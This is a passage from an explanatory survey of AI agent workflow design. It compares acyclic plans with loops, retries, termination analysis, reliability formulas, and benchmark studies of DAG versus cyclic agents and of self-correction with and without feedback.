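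Brafman and Shani consider it impossible to write out the complete tree for even moderately complex problems. Their planner picks one possible starting state and assumes only that observations will match that state. It keeps track of the other possible states and looks for a plan that ends with the agent knowing that it has reached the goal. It follows this plan until an observation differs from the assumed one, and then plans again. *Scalable Multiagent Coordination with Distributed Online Open Loop Planning* (Belzner and Gabor, 2017) describes agents that replan even more often. In a simulated factory, they make a whole open-loop plan, carry out only its first action, observe the result and start over. Both methods use a loop to work out only the part of the tree that the run reaches.

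The tree can also shrink without a loop. If two histories leave the agent with the same belief and the same number of steps left, the best way to continue is the same, so they can share a node. For example, if only the count of each of the 3 results matters, not their order, the 59,049 endings merge into 66. The merged graph is still acyclic because every arrow leads to a later step.

Putting a model inside each node shrinks the graph further. Ten nodes in a row, each showing the model the history so far and letting it choose the next action, cover all 59,049 histories. This is the unrolled agent loop. The branches still exist, but they are now in the model's responses to different prompts, so nobody can list them in advance. The graph still limits the number of steps, but inspecting it is much less useful. A reviewer can follow the paths of a small written-out tree but learns little from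 ten identical boxes labeled "ask the model".

How much the limit costs depends on how many attempts it allows. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, compare plans for building a sand castle. Digging a moat works half the time. An attempt to build the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't, and a failed attempt may destroy the moat. These are the results:

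| Plan | Chance of a castle |
|---|---|
| Fixed sequence: dig, dig, build | 43.75% |
| Acyclic: dig up to three times, stop digging once there is a moat, build once | 46.875% |
| Looping: continue until the castle stands | 100%, eventually |

The acyclic plan succeeds more often than the fixed sequence and takes fewer actions on average (2.75 rather than 3), again because it uses observation. The much larger jump to 100% comes from repeated attempts, since the acyclic plan builds only once. Ten attempts, each with a moat in place, would all fail in only one of 1,024 cases. A loop that digs whenever the moat is missing and otherwise builds needs five actions on average, so even a modest cap would seldom stop it early.

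### Tasks of unknown length

A limit restricts an agent more when nobody knows the maximum length of the task. *On Plans With Loops and Noise* (Belle, 2018) gives the example of felling a tree of unknown thickness, where each chop removes one unit. No fixed sequence of chops works for every thickness, because in this model the agent can't chop a tree that is already down, so too many chops are as bad as too few. A short loop works for every thickness: chop, check whether the tree is still standing, and repeat if it is.

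If the tree is at most 10 units thick, an acyclic plan with ten copies of "chop and check" does the same job as a loop. If the thickness could be any number, no finite acyclic plan is enough. *On the Limits of Planning over Belief States under Strict Uncertainty* (Sardina, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2006) examines a common definition of a successful plan: a plan works if it stops at the goal or if, whatever its next action reveals, the rest of the plan works. The paper proves that any plan that meets this definition has an upper limit on its number of actions, so no plan for a tree of any thickness, even one with a loop, counts as successful.

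The proof treats the possible runs as a branching structure with finitely many branches at each point. If there were no longest run, the structure would have to contain an infinite run, which would never reach the goal. The chopping loop therefore fails the test, since the agent's beliefs don't rule out a tree that never falls. Sardina and colleagues repaired the definition by considering the actual states of the world. In each state the tree falls after some finite number of chops, so the loop always ends, although no single number is enough for every state.

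Agents meet the same problem when they follow "next page" links until there are none left, or fix compiler errors that keep revealing new ones. A graph with 20 copies of the step can handle at most 20 pages. A graph that widens during the run, as LangGraph's can, can process a list of any length if the whole list is available at once. Widening doesn't help when each page contains the only link to the next.

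Any real run has a finite budget, so unrolling a loop into an acyclic graph is always possible. But the loop's limit is much easier to change. Raising it from 20 iterations to 2,000 changes one number, while the unrolled graph needs 1,980 more copies of the loop body.

### Why nobody can always tell whether a loop will end

A workflow with unlimited cycles is not guaranteed to end. Predicting whether it will is the halting problem, which no test can solve in every case. Suppose a checker could correctly predict, for every program, whether it would ever stop. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker's prediction about that program would be wrong, so the checker can't exist.

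The result applies to any Turing-complete system, meaning one that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, proved that a single transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, is not Turing complete if its numbers have fixed precision. Even if it writes out its reasoning, it can't do arithmetic correctly on inputs of every length, partly because rounding makes its representation of positions in the text repeat. But they also proved that combining such transformers with a memory, simple tools and a loop makes a Turing-complete system. *SoK* (2025), a survey of agent security, concludes that predicting whether an arbitrary agent will take a particular sensitive action is equivalent to the halting problem.

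A loop alone does not give a system this power. Viriyasuthee (2026), in *Computability of Agentic Systems*, compares designs in which the model can read only a limited amount of text at a time:

| Design | Equivalent machine |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | Finite-state machine, which has a fixed amount of memory |
| Agent that opens subtasks and returns from them, but can't rewrite past records or look up distant ones | Pushdown automaton, whose only extra memory is a stack |
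| Agent that can move freely through its stored notes and rewrite them | Turing machine |

Viriyasuthee calls the middle design "forward-only" and puts ReAct, the standard agent loop, in this class. A forward-only agent can keep opening subtasks forever, so it isn't necessarily acyclic. Because it can't look up earlier results, it has to recompute them, and reproducing a computation with N interdependent results may take a number of steps that doubles with each additional result. An agent with free access to its notes needs only about N² steps. The schedulers described earlier avoid this problem while remaining acyclic, because they store each result and pass it to every step that needs it.

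Real computers have finite memory, which makes the halting problem solvable in principle. *A toolbox for left-orders of low complexity* (2025), a mathematics paper, explains that a machine with bounded memory has only finitely many configurations. You could run it until it stops or repeats a configuration, and a repeat would mean it never stops. This test is useless in practice, since a kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² configurations and an agent also receives new input.

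Individual loops can still be predictable despite the general result. *Hierarchical Decompositions and Termination Analysis for Generalized Planning* (Srivastava, 2022) describes a test that can prove termination for broad classes of plans with loops. The test never certifies a plan that could run forever, but it fails to certify some that would stop. The simplest argument for termination is that some quantity falls on every pass. A loop that removes one file from a finite list on each pass must end if nothing adds files, but a loop that edits code until the tests pass has no quantity that must fall each time.

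Another option is to check a loop only up to a certain size. Levesque (2005), in *Planning with Loops*, separated generating such plans from verifying them, and Srivastava credits him with the idea of validating them up to a chosen bound. The tree-felling loop, for example, could be checked for every thickness up to 100, with the risk that it might fail on thicker trees.

Plans with loops can be harder to check than acyclic ones, even in finite problems. Littman and colleagues studied how hard it is to tell whether a plan's chance of success exceeds a given threshold. The difficulty is the same for acyclic and looping plans if the problem description lists every state separately. But if it describes states more compactly, as combinations of true-or-false properties, the task is PP-complete for acyclic plans and PSPACE-complete for looping ones. PSPACE contains every problem in PP, and researchers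 generally believe it also contains harder ones.

### What a retry is worth

A more everyday use of a loop is to try again after an error. Suppose that a workflow has ten steps, each of which comes out right 95% of the time, and that all ten must be right. If errors are independent, the chance of success is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

Now suppose that a verifier, such as a test suite, checks each step and catches every error, and that the agent may repeat a failed step once. A step then fails only if both attempts do, which has a probability of 0.05² = 0.0025. The workflow succeeds with probability

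0.9975¹⁰ ≈ 97.5%

Most verifiers miss some errors. If p is the chance that an attempt is right and c is the share of errors that the verifier catches, the chance that a step ends up right after at most one retry is

s = p + (1 − p) · c · p

This assumes that the verifier never rejects correct work. With p = 0.95 and c = 0.5, s is 0.97375, and ten steps succeed together about 77% of the time. Additional retries add very little:

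| Retries allowed per step | Verifier catches every error | Verifier catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| 1 | 97.5% | 76.6% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 77.1% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 77.1% |

The right-hand column stops rising because the agent never retries an error that nobody has noticed. Nearly all of the remaining failures are of this silent kind. In this example, improving the verifier would do far more than raising the number of retries. (How good real verifiers are is a question for a later section.)

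How soon the verifier finds the error also matters. If it can judge only the finished result, the agent has to repeat all ten steps. With a perfect verifier, one complete rerun raises the chance of success from 60% to 84%, and reaching 97.4% takes four runs in total. Retrying individual steps raises it to 97.5% and adds only half a step to the average run, while allowing a single complete rerun adds four steps.

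An acyclic graph with a spare copy of each step gives the same 97.5%. The spare copies don't help when an error in the second step becomes visible only in the seventh, because the agent then has to return to the second step and redo the steps that depended on it. An acyclic graph can allow for this too, but it needs new copies of all the steps from the second onward.

### When errors repeat

The assumption of independent attempts is often the weakest part of the calculation. A model that misread the instructions the first time may well misread them again. Let q be the chance that a retry succeeds after a first failure. With a perfect verifier and one retry, each step is right with probability 0.95 + 0.05q. If q is 0.95, as under independence, the workflow succeeds 97.5% of the time. If q is 0.5, it succeeds 78% of the time, which is about the same rate as with independent attempts and a verifier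 that misses half of all errors. If q is 0, it succeeds 60% of the time, the same as without a retry.

In one of Belle's variations on the tree example, each chop has an independent 10% chance of doing nothing, so the agent can overcome failures by continuing to chop. In another, there is a 20% chance that the tree is made of metal and no chop ever has any effect. In that case, the loop fells the tree 80% of the time and runs forever otherwise.

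Repeated failure is informative. Suppose that both variations apply and that a wooden tree would need only one successful chop. If the tree is still standing after one chop, the probability that it is metal rises from 20% to 71%, and after two chops to 96%. The agent should then change its approach instead of trying a third time. If it chose the axe in an earlier step, it has to go back to that step, which a local retry does not allow.

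### Reliability formulas for whole workflows

Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows*, give formulas for several ways of combining agents, also on the assumption of independent failures. They write ρ for the probability that an agent's output is acceptable. The last column shows the result if every ρ is 0.95:

| Arrangement | Reliability | Example |
|---|---|---|
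| n agents in sequence | ρ₁ · ρ₂ · … · ρₙ | 60% for ten agents |
| Two in parallel, both needed | ρᵢρⱼ | 90% |
| Two in parallel, one enough | 1 − (1 − ρᵢ)(1 − ρⱼ) | 99.75% |
| Two in a feedback loop, K rounds | (ρᵢρⱼ)ᴷ | 90% for one round, 60% for five |

The sequential formula is the ten-step calculation without retries. Running two agents in parallel when one success is enough gives the same 99.75% as a single retry with a perfect verifier, and both need a way to recognize which output is right. The parallel version takes less time when the first attempt fails, but it always runs two attempts, while the retry version averages 1.05.

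The feedback formula seems to imply that every additional round makes the result worse. This follows from the condition that both agents must be correct in every round, which turns five rounds between two agents into a chain of ten steps. Yang and Zhu introduce the formula for debates, verification loops and iterative planning, in which agents refine a solution. But it leaves no room for one round to repair a mistake from an earlier one. If a single good round is enough and a perfect verifier recognizes it, the reliability is instead

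1 − (1 − ρᵢρⱼ)ᴷ

which is over 99.99% for five rounds. Real loops lie somewhere between the two formulas, depending on how often a new round corrects an error and how often it spoils something that was right.

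## How much success is lost when an agent may not go back?

How much success is lost depends heavily on the task. The most direct evidence comes from Gharzeddine and Saab, who ran the same model on the same tasks and changed only how the work was organized and which subtask could come next. On the harder crafting tasks, a DAG without retries solved less than a quarter as many tasks as an ordinary agent loop. On household tasks, it solved about 50% more than the loop.

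### The five designs

The study's ordinary loop is ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"), which Yao and colleagues presented in 2023. Before each tool call, the model writes a short note about the information it has and what to try next. An agent looking for a mug might note that mugs are often in cupboards, open a cupboard, find it empty and note that it should try the next one. The loop doesn't restrict the agent's next action, so the agent can return to any earlier part of the task.

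The other four designs split the work among three roles. A planner writes a list of subtasks. An executor works on one subtask at a time in its own loop of tool calls. A router then reads the results, updates a set of shared notes and picks the next subtask. The designs differ in what the router may pick:

- In the DAG without retry, it can only move forward.
- In the DAG with local retry, it can also repeat the current subtask.
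- In the two complete cyclic graphs, it can pick any subtask at any time, guided by written criteria such as "if verification fails, return to Execute".

One of the two cyclic graphs is task-specific, with new subtasks for every task, and the other is generic, with one set of subtasks for a whole benchmark. The DAGs are also task-specific, so comparing them with the task-specific cyclic graph is the fairest test of the effect of going back.

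All the roles used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and each design ran with three random seeds. Gharzeddine and Saab chose a weak model on purpose, because a strong one solves so many of these tasks alone that a workflow has little left to rescue. Each run had a cap on tool calls, and in the four graph designs each visit to a subtask had its own, usually smaller cap:

| Test set | Tasks | Calls per run | Calls per subtask visit |
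|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, depth 2 | 203 | 30 | 5 |
| TextCraft, depth 3 | 82 | 50 | 5 |
| TextCraft, depth 4 | 11 | 100 | 5 |
| ALFWorld | 134 | 75 | 15 |
| Finance-Agent | 35 | 20 | 20 |

These are the success rates on the two sets that separate the designs best:

| Design | TextCraft, depth 3 | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 82.5% | 33.8% |
| DAG without retry | 17.9% | 52.2% |
| DAG with local retry | 61.0% | 44.3% |
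| Cyclic graph, task-specific | 50.4% | 58.2% |
| Cyclic graph, generic | 71.5% | 56.7% |

### TextCraft: a chain of prerequisites

In TextCraft, the agent has to make an item in a crafting game. For example, polished granite requires granite, which requires diorite, which the agent makes from quartz and cobblestone. A task's depth is the number of intermediate steps. The agent can check its inventory at any time, so once it has worked out the chain of steps, it only has to carry them out.

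A task like this seems ideal for a forward-only workflow, but the DAG without retry did worst at every depth:

| Design | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 94.3% | 82.5% | 45.5% |
| Cyclic graph, generic | 93.9% | 71.5% | 36.4% |
| Cyclic graph, task-specific | 85.2% | 50.4% | 15.2% |
| DAG without retry | 58.6% | 17.9% | 0% |

Part of the reason is probably the cap of five calls per visit. The task-specific cyclic graphs averaged slightly under five subtasks at depth 3. If the DAGs were about the same size, a run without retries could make at most 25 or so of its 50 permitted calls. The shortfall would be worse at depth 4, where successful runs of the cyclic graphs took 69 calls on average. The DAG without retry could therefore make fewer calls, in addition to being unable to go back.

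Letting the agent repeat its current subtask raised success at depth 3 from 17.9% to 61.0%, which closed four-fifths of the gap to the better cyclic graph. The first version of the study, from April 2026, did not include a DAG with retries, so forward-only execution appeared to lower success by 54 points compared with that cyclic graph. The version published in August added one, and the difference fell to 10.5 points.

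The DAG with local retry was 10.6 points ahead of the task-specific cyclic graph. Gharzeddine and Saab attribute such results to the overhead of coordination. A router that may go anywhere can send the agent back to work it has already done, and each visit uses up calls. In a later set of experiments at depth 4, successful runs of the task-specific graph averaged 17 subtask visits but covered only four different subtasks. ReAct avoids handovers between subtasks because a single model keeps the whole history in its context.

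The depth-4 column is weak evidence because it covers only 11 tasks. Each task is worth about nine percentage points, and ReAct leads the generic graph by a single task.

### ALFWorld: a search with a limited view

ALFWorld simulates a household in text. The agent might have to find a pencil and put it on a shelf, but it sees only what is at its current location. According to Sun and colleagues, the object may be in any of more than 50 places.

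Gharzeddine and Saab describe a successful run of the pencil task. The agent found the pencil on a desk, then repeatedly picked it up and put it back. The router detected the repetition and moved the agent on to the subtask of placing the pencil, but there the agent kept picking up a keychain and putting it down. The router then sent the agent back to the subtask of locating the pencil, which a DAG would have forbidden, and the run succeeded.

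In another run, the task was to put a clean egg in the microwave. The agent repeatedly took the egg out of the fridge and put it back. The router sent it through seven subtask visits, and the agent did the same at the sink, where it had already cleaned the egg. It used all 75 calls without finishing the task. Being allowed to go back didn't help, because the executor repeated its mistake wherever the router sent it.

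On average, the task-specific cyclic graph beat the DAG with local retry by 13.9 points, the reverse of the result on TextCraft. This fits Gharzeddine and Saab's explanation that an agent has little reason to go back when it knows the chain of prerequisites, but when searching it often learns late that it looked in the wrong place or lost track of an object.

The size of the benefit is less certain, because retries lowered the DAG's success on ALFWorld from 52.2% to 44.3%. The budget may again be responsible. Five visits of 15 calls use up all 75, so an early retry can leave no calls for the last subtask. Retries were also common in the DAG runs that Gharzeddine and Saab audited across the test sets, where 56% of the moves that did not end a run repeated the current subtask.

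The cyclic graphs gained only 6.0 and 4.5 points over the DAG without retry. Each design had 402 runs (134 tasks with three seeds each). If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference between two designs would be about 3.5 points, so chance could explain either gain.

Being unable to go back can't explain ReAct's low score, because a ReAct agent can return to an earlier step at any time. Even the DAG without retry scored 18 points higher. The graph designs share a planner that breaks up the task and a router that keeps notes and can detect repetition, and these are more likely than cycles to explain the gap. The ReAct baseline may also be unusually weak. In 2023, Sun and colleagues measured ReAct at 61.9% and 47.8% on 134 ALFWorld tasks with two older models and a cap of only 50 actions. Their prompts included worked examples, which can make a large difference. A ReAct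 agent at that level would roughly match the cyclic graphs.

### Finance-Agent: no clear difference

The Finance-Agent questions require searching company filings and the web. ReAct answered 12.4% correctly, the DAG without retry 9.5%, the task-specific cyclic graph 14.3% and the generic cyclic graph 15.2%. The highest and lowest scores differ by the equivalent of two of the 35 questions.

Gharzeddine and Saab conclude that finding the right documents and combining the evidence are the hard parts, and that no workflow supplies those skills. The test was also poorly suited to comparing the designs, because one visit to a subtask could use all 20 calls allowed for the run, so an agent in any of the graphs could behave like a single loop. In their later runs with gpt-4o-mini, successful agents on the cyclic graphs never repeated a subtask.

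Stronger executors did not change this result. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ReAct succeeded in 16 of 70 runs and the generic cyclic graph in 12 of 70. The graph made almost twice as many tool calls as ReAct and exhausted its budget in 44% of runs, compared with 11% for ReAct.

### What the extra freedom cost

Gharzeddine and Saab compared the tokens that ReAct and the cyclic graphs used on tasks that both had solved. The table gives the extra tokens used by the graphs. In the last two columns, the executor and router ran on gpt-5-mini, a stronger model, and so did ReAct:

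| Test set | Task-specific, gpt-4o-mini | Generic, gpt-4o-mini | Task-specific, gpt-5-mini | Generic, gpt-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, depth 2 | +15% | −5% | +338% | +383% |
| TextCraft, depth 3 | +125% | +22% | +295% | +195% |
| TextCraft, depth 4 | +54% | +129% | +296% | +181% |
| ALFWorld | +290% | +279% | +84% | +97% |
| Finance-Agent | +23% | +128% | +64% | +161% |

On ALFWorld with gpt-4o-mini, where the cyclic graphs had their clearest advantage over ReAct, they cost almost four times as much. Most of the extra cost probably comes from dividing the work among several roles, not from the cycles. The cost comparison leaves out the DAGs, but they also use a planner and a model between subtasks. In successful ALFWorld runs, the DAG without retry made 28 tool calls on average, compared with 29 and 30 for the cyclic graphs and 13 for ReAct.

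### Results with a stronger model

Further runs replaced gpt-4o-mini with gpt-5-mini in some roles and also gave the planner summaries of earlier successes. Even with gpt-4o-mini in every role, the summaries raised the task-specific cyclic graph's success rate on ALFWorld from 58.2% to 71.9%. This gain of 13.7 percentage points is about as large as the graph's lead over the DAG with local retry.

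On TextCraft at depth 3, the generic graph had a success rate of 69.5% when every role used gpt-4o-mini. A better planner made no difference (68.7%), but a better router raised the success rate to 91.1%, a better executor to 95.5%, and both together to 100%. On ALFWorld, a better executor and router raised the generic graph's success rate from 65.7% to 91.5%, and the task-specific graph reached 96.3% with gpt-5-mini in all three roles.

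These gains are larger than most of the differences between cyclic and acyclic designs, and they remove much of the reason for having a graph. Judging by the token figures, ReAct with gpt-5-mini solved every TextCraft task that the generic graph solved, using between a fifth and just over a third of the tokens.

Gharzeddine and Saab describe the DAG as using gpt-4o-mini throughout, and even gpt-5-mini is weak by the standards of late 2026, so we can't tell from the study how much a better model loses when it can't go back. It may lose less because it makes fewer mistakes that need correcting, or more because a good router is better at choosing when to return.

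### Sending the agent to random subtasks

In a stress test of the cyclic graphs, the harness moved the agent to a different, randomly chosen subtask with 50% probability after each tool call. At depth 3 of TextCraft, the success rate fell from 57.3% to 19.5% with the task-specific graph, but only from 69.5% to 65.4% with the generic graph. On ALFWorld, the success rates with the two graphs fell from 71.9% to about 62% and from 65.7% to about 51%.

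Gharzeddine and Saab see this as a sign that generic graphs recover well from disruption. It could also mean that the router's choices contributed little on TextCraft, since random moves barely reduced success. The executors in these runs had access to every tool, and a generic subtask such as "acquire raw materials" hardly limits what they do. A variant that gave each executor only some of the tools also supports this second interpretation, as the task-specific graph solved 39.7% of depth-2 tasks normally and 41.7% under random redirection.

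Nobody applied the same disturbance to the DAGs, so the test can't tell us whether cycles make an agent more robust.

### Agents that can't see their results

Every design in the study, including the DAGs, lets the executor loop inside a subtask. In the pencil run, most of the movement between desk and shelf happened within one subtask, so a DAG would have allowed it. The study therefore measures only the loss from restricting transitions between subtasks. An open-loop agent would probably lose more.

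Older studies often suggest that this loss is large, but they don't isolate it. The AdaPlanner system of Sun and colleagues writes its plan as a Python program with a check after each subgoal, for instance that the agent is now holding the lettuce. If a check fails, the model rewrites the plan and resumes partway through. With GPT-3.5, AdaPlanner solved 80.6% of ALFWorld tasks, and success rose with each further round of replanning. ReAct solved 47.8%, but it is also a closed-loop agent, since it reads every result. When AdaPlanner wrote its plans in ordinary language instead of code, its success fell from 81% to 46%, so its lead over ReAct may owe more to the code format than to replanning.

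Robot experiments have compared planning once with replanning, but the experimenters' choices can determine the result. In *AEROS* (2026), a robot that replanned after every step succeeded in all 100 trials, and one that planned once succeeded in 70. The experimenters set an alignment step to fail 30% of the time, so we would expect a plan with no way to recover to succeed 70% of the time. If the step had failed 5% of the time, replanning would presumably have raised the success rate by only about five percentage points.

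Replanning also gives an agent more computation. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) tested planners that use a neural network to predict the effects of many possible action sequences and then pick the best. With the same search budget per plan, planning once did worse than replanning in every case, but a replanning agent uses that budget repeatedly. When both had the same total budget on Push-T, a block-pushing task, planning once succeeded in 70 of 144 episodes and replanning in 52. In PointMaze, a navigation task, replanning succeeded more often (89.6% against 77.1%) even though it searched far fewer sequences in total.

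A cleaner test with a recent language model comes from Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Run, Read Back, Refine*. Their agent writes scripts for commercial chip-design software, and they tested it on 449 tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They kept the model and tools the same and changed only what the agent saw after running its code:

| What a code run returned | Success | Tool calls per task | Seconds per task |
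|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.8% | 16.6 | 274 |
| Pass or fail | 71.9% | 43.2 | 682 |
| Full output | 76.5% | 25.6 | 550 |

Hiding the results lowered the success rate by 7.7 points, a modest loss compared with those on TextCraft. The agent could still look up documentation, which mattered more than seeing the results of its own code, since the model solved only 19.7% of the tasks with no tools at all.

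The middle row shows a risk of simplifying feedback. An agent that knew only that its code had failed made the most tool calls and took the longest, apparently because it had to guess at the cause. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) reports a similar result for a system that plans how to control machines. With all three models tested, including GPT-5, the full system beat a version that couldn't replan. But a version that could replan with less informative feedback also did poorly.

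Liu and colleagues also limited how often the agent could run its code, on the 158 tasks for one of the programs. With full output, it solved 63.8% when it had one run, 69.1% with three, 77.7% with ten and 82.5% with no limit. An agent that could run code without this limit but saw no results solved 73.4% of the tasks, so a cap of one or three runs was worse than hiding the output. This seems to be because capped agents often left their work unfinished, so a low limit does more than reduce the information an agent receives. Delayed output was of little use, since agents that saw the output of the previous run instead of the current one solved 73.0%, about the same as with no output.

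Experiments that remove observation can easily change something else too. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) tested 12 models on winning endgames of Chinese chess against a strong program. In the normal setting, each model saw an updated board after every move and could test lines of play on a copy. In the restricted setting, it saw the board once and then had to keep track of the moves. Average success fell from 4.15% to 1.82%, and every model did worse.

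The restricted setting also used a different prompt. Chai and colleagues therefore tested two models again with the prompt held fixed, on positions that those models had won before:

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Board updates and commands for inspecting the position | 39.7% | 48.3% |
| Neither, same prompt | 38.1% | 41.7% |
| Original restricted setting | 9.5% | 20.0% |

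Most of the apparent loss from not seeing the board disappeared. These agents still learned the opponent's moves, and a strong model can infer where the pieces are from those moves. An open-loop agent, by contrast, would have to choose all its moves before the opponent replied.

### Agents that can't backtrack

Some recent experiments let the agent keep observing and remove only its ability to undo or return. In *BEAP-Agent* (2026), an agent that operates a computer through its screen completed 28.2% of tasks with backtracking and 26.3% without. Removing the component that tracks progress and updates the plan had a larger effect, reducing success to 23.6%.

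Backtracking can also save work, because an agent that can't leave a bad path may spend more effort on it. The agent in *Failure is Feedback* (2026) searches for information by following links between documents. Without backtracking, the share of relevant items among its top ten results fell by 4.5 to 6.6 points, and the agent ran for about 80% longer and made 57% to 61% more model calls.

*Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) had models solve puzzles by drawing a path one step at a time. When they could undo steps, all of them finished more puzzles instead of getting stuck. Qwen 3 32B finished 89%, up from 60%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS finished 94%, up from 85%, but the share it solved correctly fell by 5.8 points. Backtracking got models out of dead ends, but they still had to recognize a correct path, and those that backtracked most tended to be the least accurate.

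*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) compared fixed and changing plans for web agents on 158 hard tasks and found fixed plans more consistent. Agents that kept revising their plans often repeated actions, lost track of their progress or marked subtasks complete too early. Agents with fixed plans still chose each click in response to the current page, so they kept that inner loop and gave up only the ability to revise the plan.

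## When does another round improve the answer?

When an agent retries a task, the second attempt may succeed because the agent learned something from the first, or just because it had another try. Learning from an attempt requires waiting for its result, but an acyclic workflow can get the benefit of extra tries by making several independent attempts in parallel and keeping the best one.

### The refine-and-check loop

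*Self-Refine* (2023) is an early form of the loop. One model writes a draft, gives feedback on it, and revises it using that feedback, with a separate prompt for each step. The model then repeats the last two steps. According to *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), the loop stops after a set number of rounds or when the output no longer improves.

In *Reflexion* (2023), an agent attempts a whole task and receives a score or a pass/fail result from outside the model. The model writes a short lesson from that result, and the harness adds the lesson to the prompt for the next attempt. Over 12 rounds, this raised success on ALFWorld's household tasks by 22 percentage points.

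Feedback can come from three sources:

- The world, through a test run, a simulator or a search result. This can contain facts that the model didn't have.
- Another model acting as a judge. It may notice different errors, but it can also be wrong.
- The model's own rereading of its answer, which adds no facts.

For the failing test, these would mean rerunning the test, asking a second model to review the patch, and asking the first model to check its own patch.

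A round can also do harm. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write p for the share of first answers that are right, r for the share of wrong answers that a revision fixes, and d for the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − p)r − pd

which is positive only if p < r/(r + d). Suppose that a revision fixes 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. A model that starts at 60% gains 5 points, but one that starts at 90% loses 2.5. The better the first answers are, the more careful the reviewer has to be.

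### Rereading without new information

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review their answers and answer again, with no outside help. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. All four models ended with lower scores on both benchmarks. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't tell whether their own reasoning was correct.

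They also explained why earlier studies had found improvements. Some, including *Reflexion*, used the correct answer to decide when to stop, so the model never had a chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-4's score on GSM8K rose to 97.5% with this help. Other studies gave the loop more model responses than the method they compared it with. Three copies of a model debating one another scored 83.0% with nine responses, but a majority vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2%. In *Self-Refine*, the first prompt for one writing task lacked instructions that the feedback prompt contained. When the first prompt was complete, a single call scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

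More recent models do better, especially on tasks where an answer is easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. A solution may be hard to find, but checking one only requires substituting the values. Rereading their answers raised DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy from 78.6% to 92.7% and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

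The gains were smaller on problems without such a check. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a hard reasoning benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed 12.75% of its answers and spoiled 13.25%. That gives r = 0.20 and d = 0.38. At those rates, revision would help only a model that started below 34% accuracy, and Haiku started at 35%. Gemini 3 Pro went from 84.0% to 85.1% on the same questions. Stav and colleagues compared each revised answer with a single first answer, so even the large SAT gains may partly come from the extra computation.

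### Models trained to reason at length

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and they often correct mistakes along the way. This happens within one model call, so banning cycles in the workflow doesn't affect it. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning and found that every model tested could correct some of them, but all except DeepSeek's R1 still lost a meaningful amount of accuracy.

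A separate round of critique and revision seems to add little for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-Next. Yang and colleagues had both models critique and revise their answers to 60 math problems and 100 programming problems. Across the 320 answers, revision turned two failures into successes and two successes into failures. One of the two improvements only replaced an empty reply.

How the harness asks for another attempt also matters. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* that "Please re-answer" worked better on competition math than asking the model to find problems in its previous answer. With the second prompt, some Qwen3 models became less accurate over successive rounds. Training models to correct themselves may help. *Multi-Layer GRPO* (2025) reports that self-correction usually made answers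 worse, but that a model could learn to fix errors through reinforcement learning on its own correction attempts.

### Feedback from a simulator or a test

Engineering design gives a loop much better feedback. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li et al., 2025) collects 101 design tasks in nine fields, such as control systems, robotics and computer hardware. A simulator or test program checks each design against requirements, such as how fast a controller settles, and returns a pass or fail, a score out of 100 and a log.

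OpenAI's o3 did best in single attempts, passing 34% of the time. Guo and colleagues then let four models revise their designs on 71 of the tasks. In each round, the model received its previous designs with their scores, measurements and logs. After ten rounds, o3 passed almost 60%.

The loop did not help with analog circuits. No model had passed any of the five tasks in a single attempt, and the designs still failed after ten rounds. A simulator can show that an amplifier misses its target without showing how to fix it, so a model that lacks the engineering knowledge may not be able to use the result. This is consistent with what Guo and colleagues found when they analyzed failed designs from three models. The most common errors were gaps in engineering knowledge and broken constraints.

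*Iterative Policy Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis* (2026) compared types of feedback in one system, where a language model repeatedly rewrites the code of a decision-making policy. When the model received an analysis of the policy's behavior, the policy's score stayed above 839 over four revisions. When it received only the raw record of that behavior, the score dipped to 415 along the way but reached a high level. When it received no feedback from running the policy, its revisions made the score collapse.

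Simply telling an agent whether its answer was right can make another round more useful. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports an experiment in which six models from OpenAI and Anthropic could keep submitting answers. In one condition, the harness told them whether each answer was right, and in the other it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, resubmission added 25.2 points with the correctness signal and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, it added 16.0 points with the signal and 12.7 without it. The signal made no significant difference on the other three benchmarks.

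The gains without the signal come partly from the scoring, which counted a run as solved if any of its submissions was right. On most of the benchmarks, scoring only the first or last submission gave lower results. On a set of medical questions, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

### How much is just extra computation?
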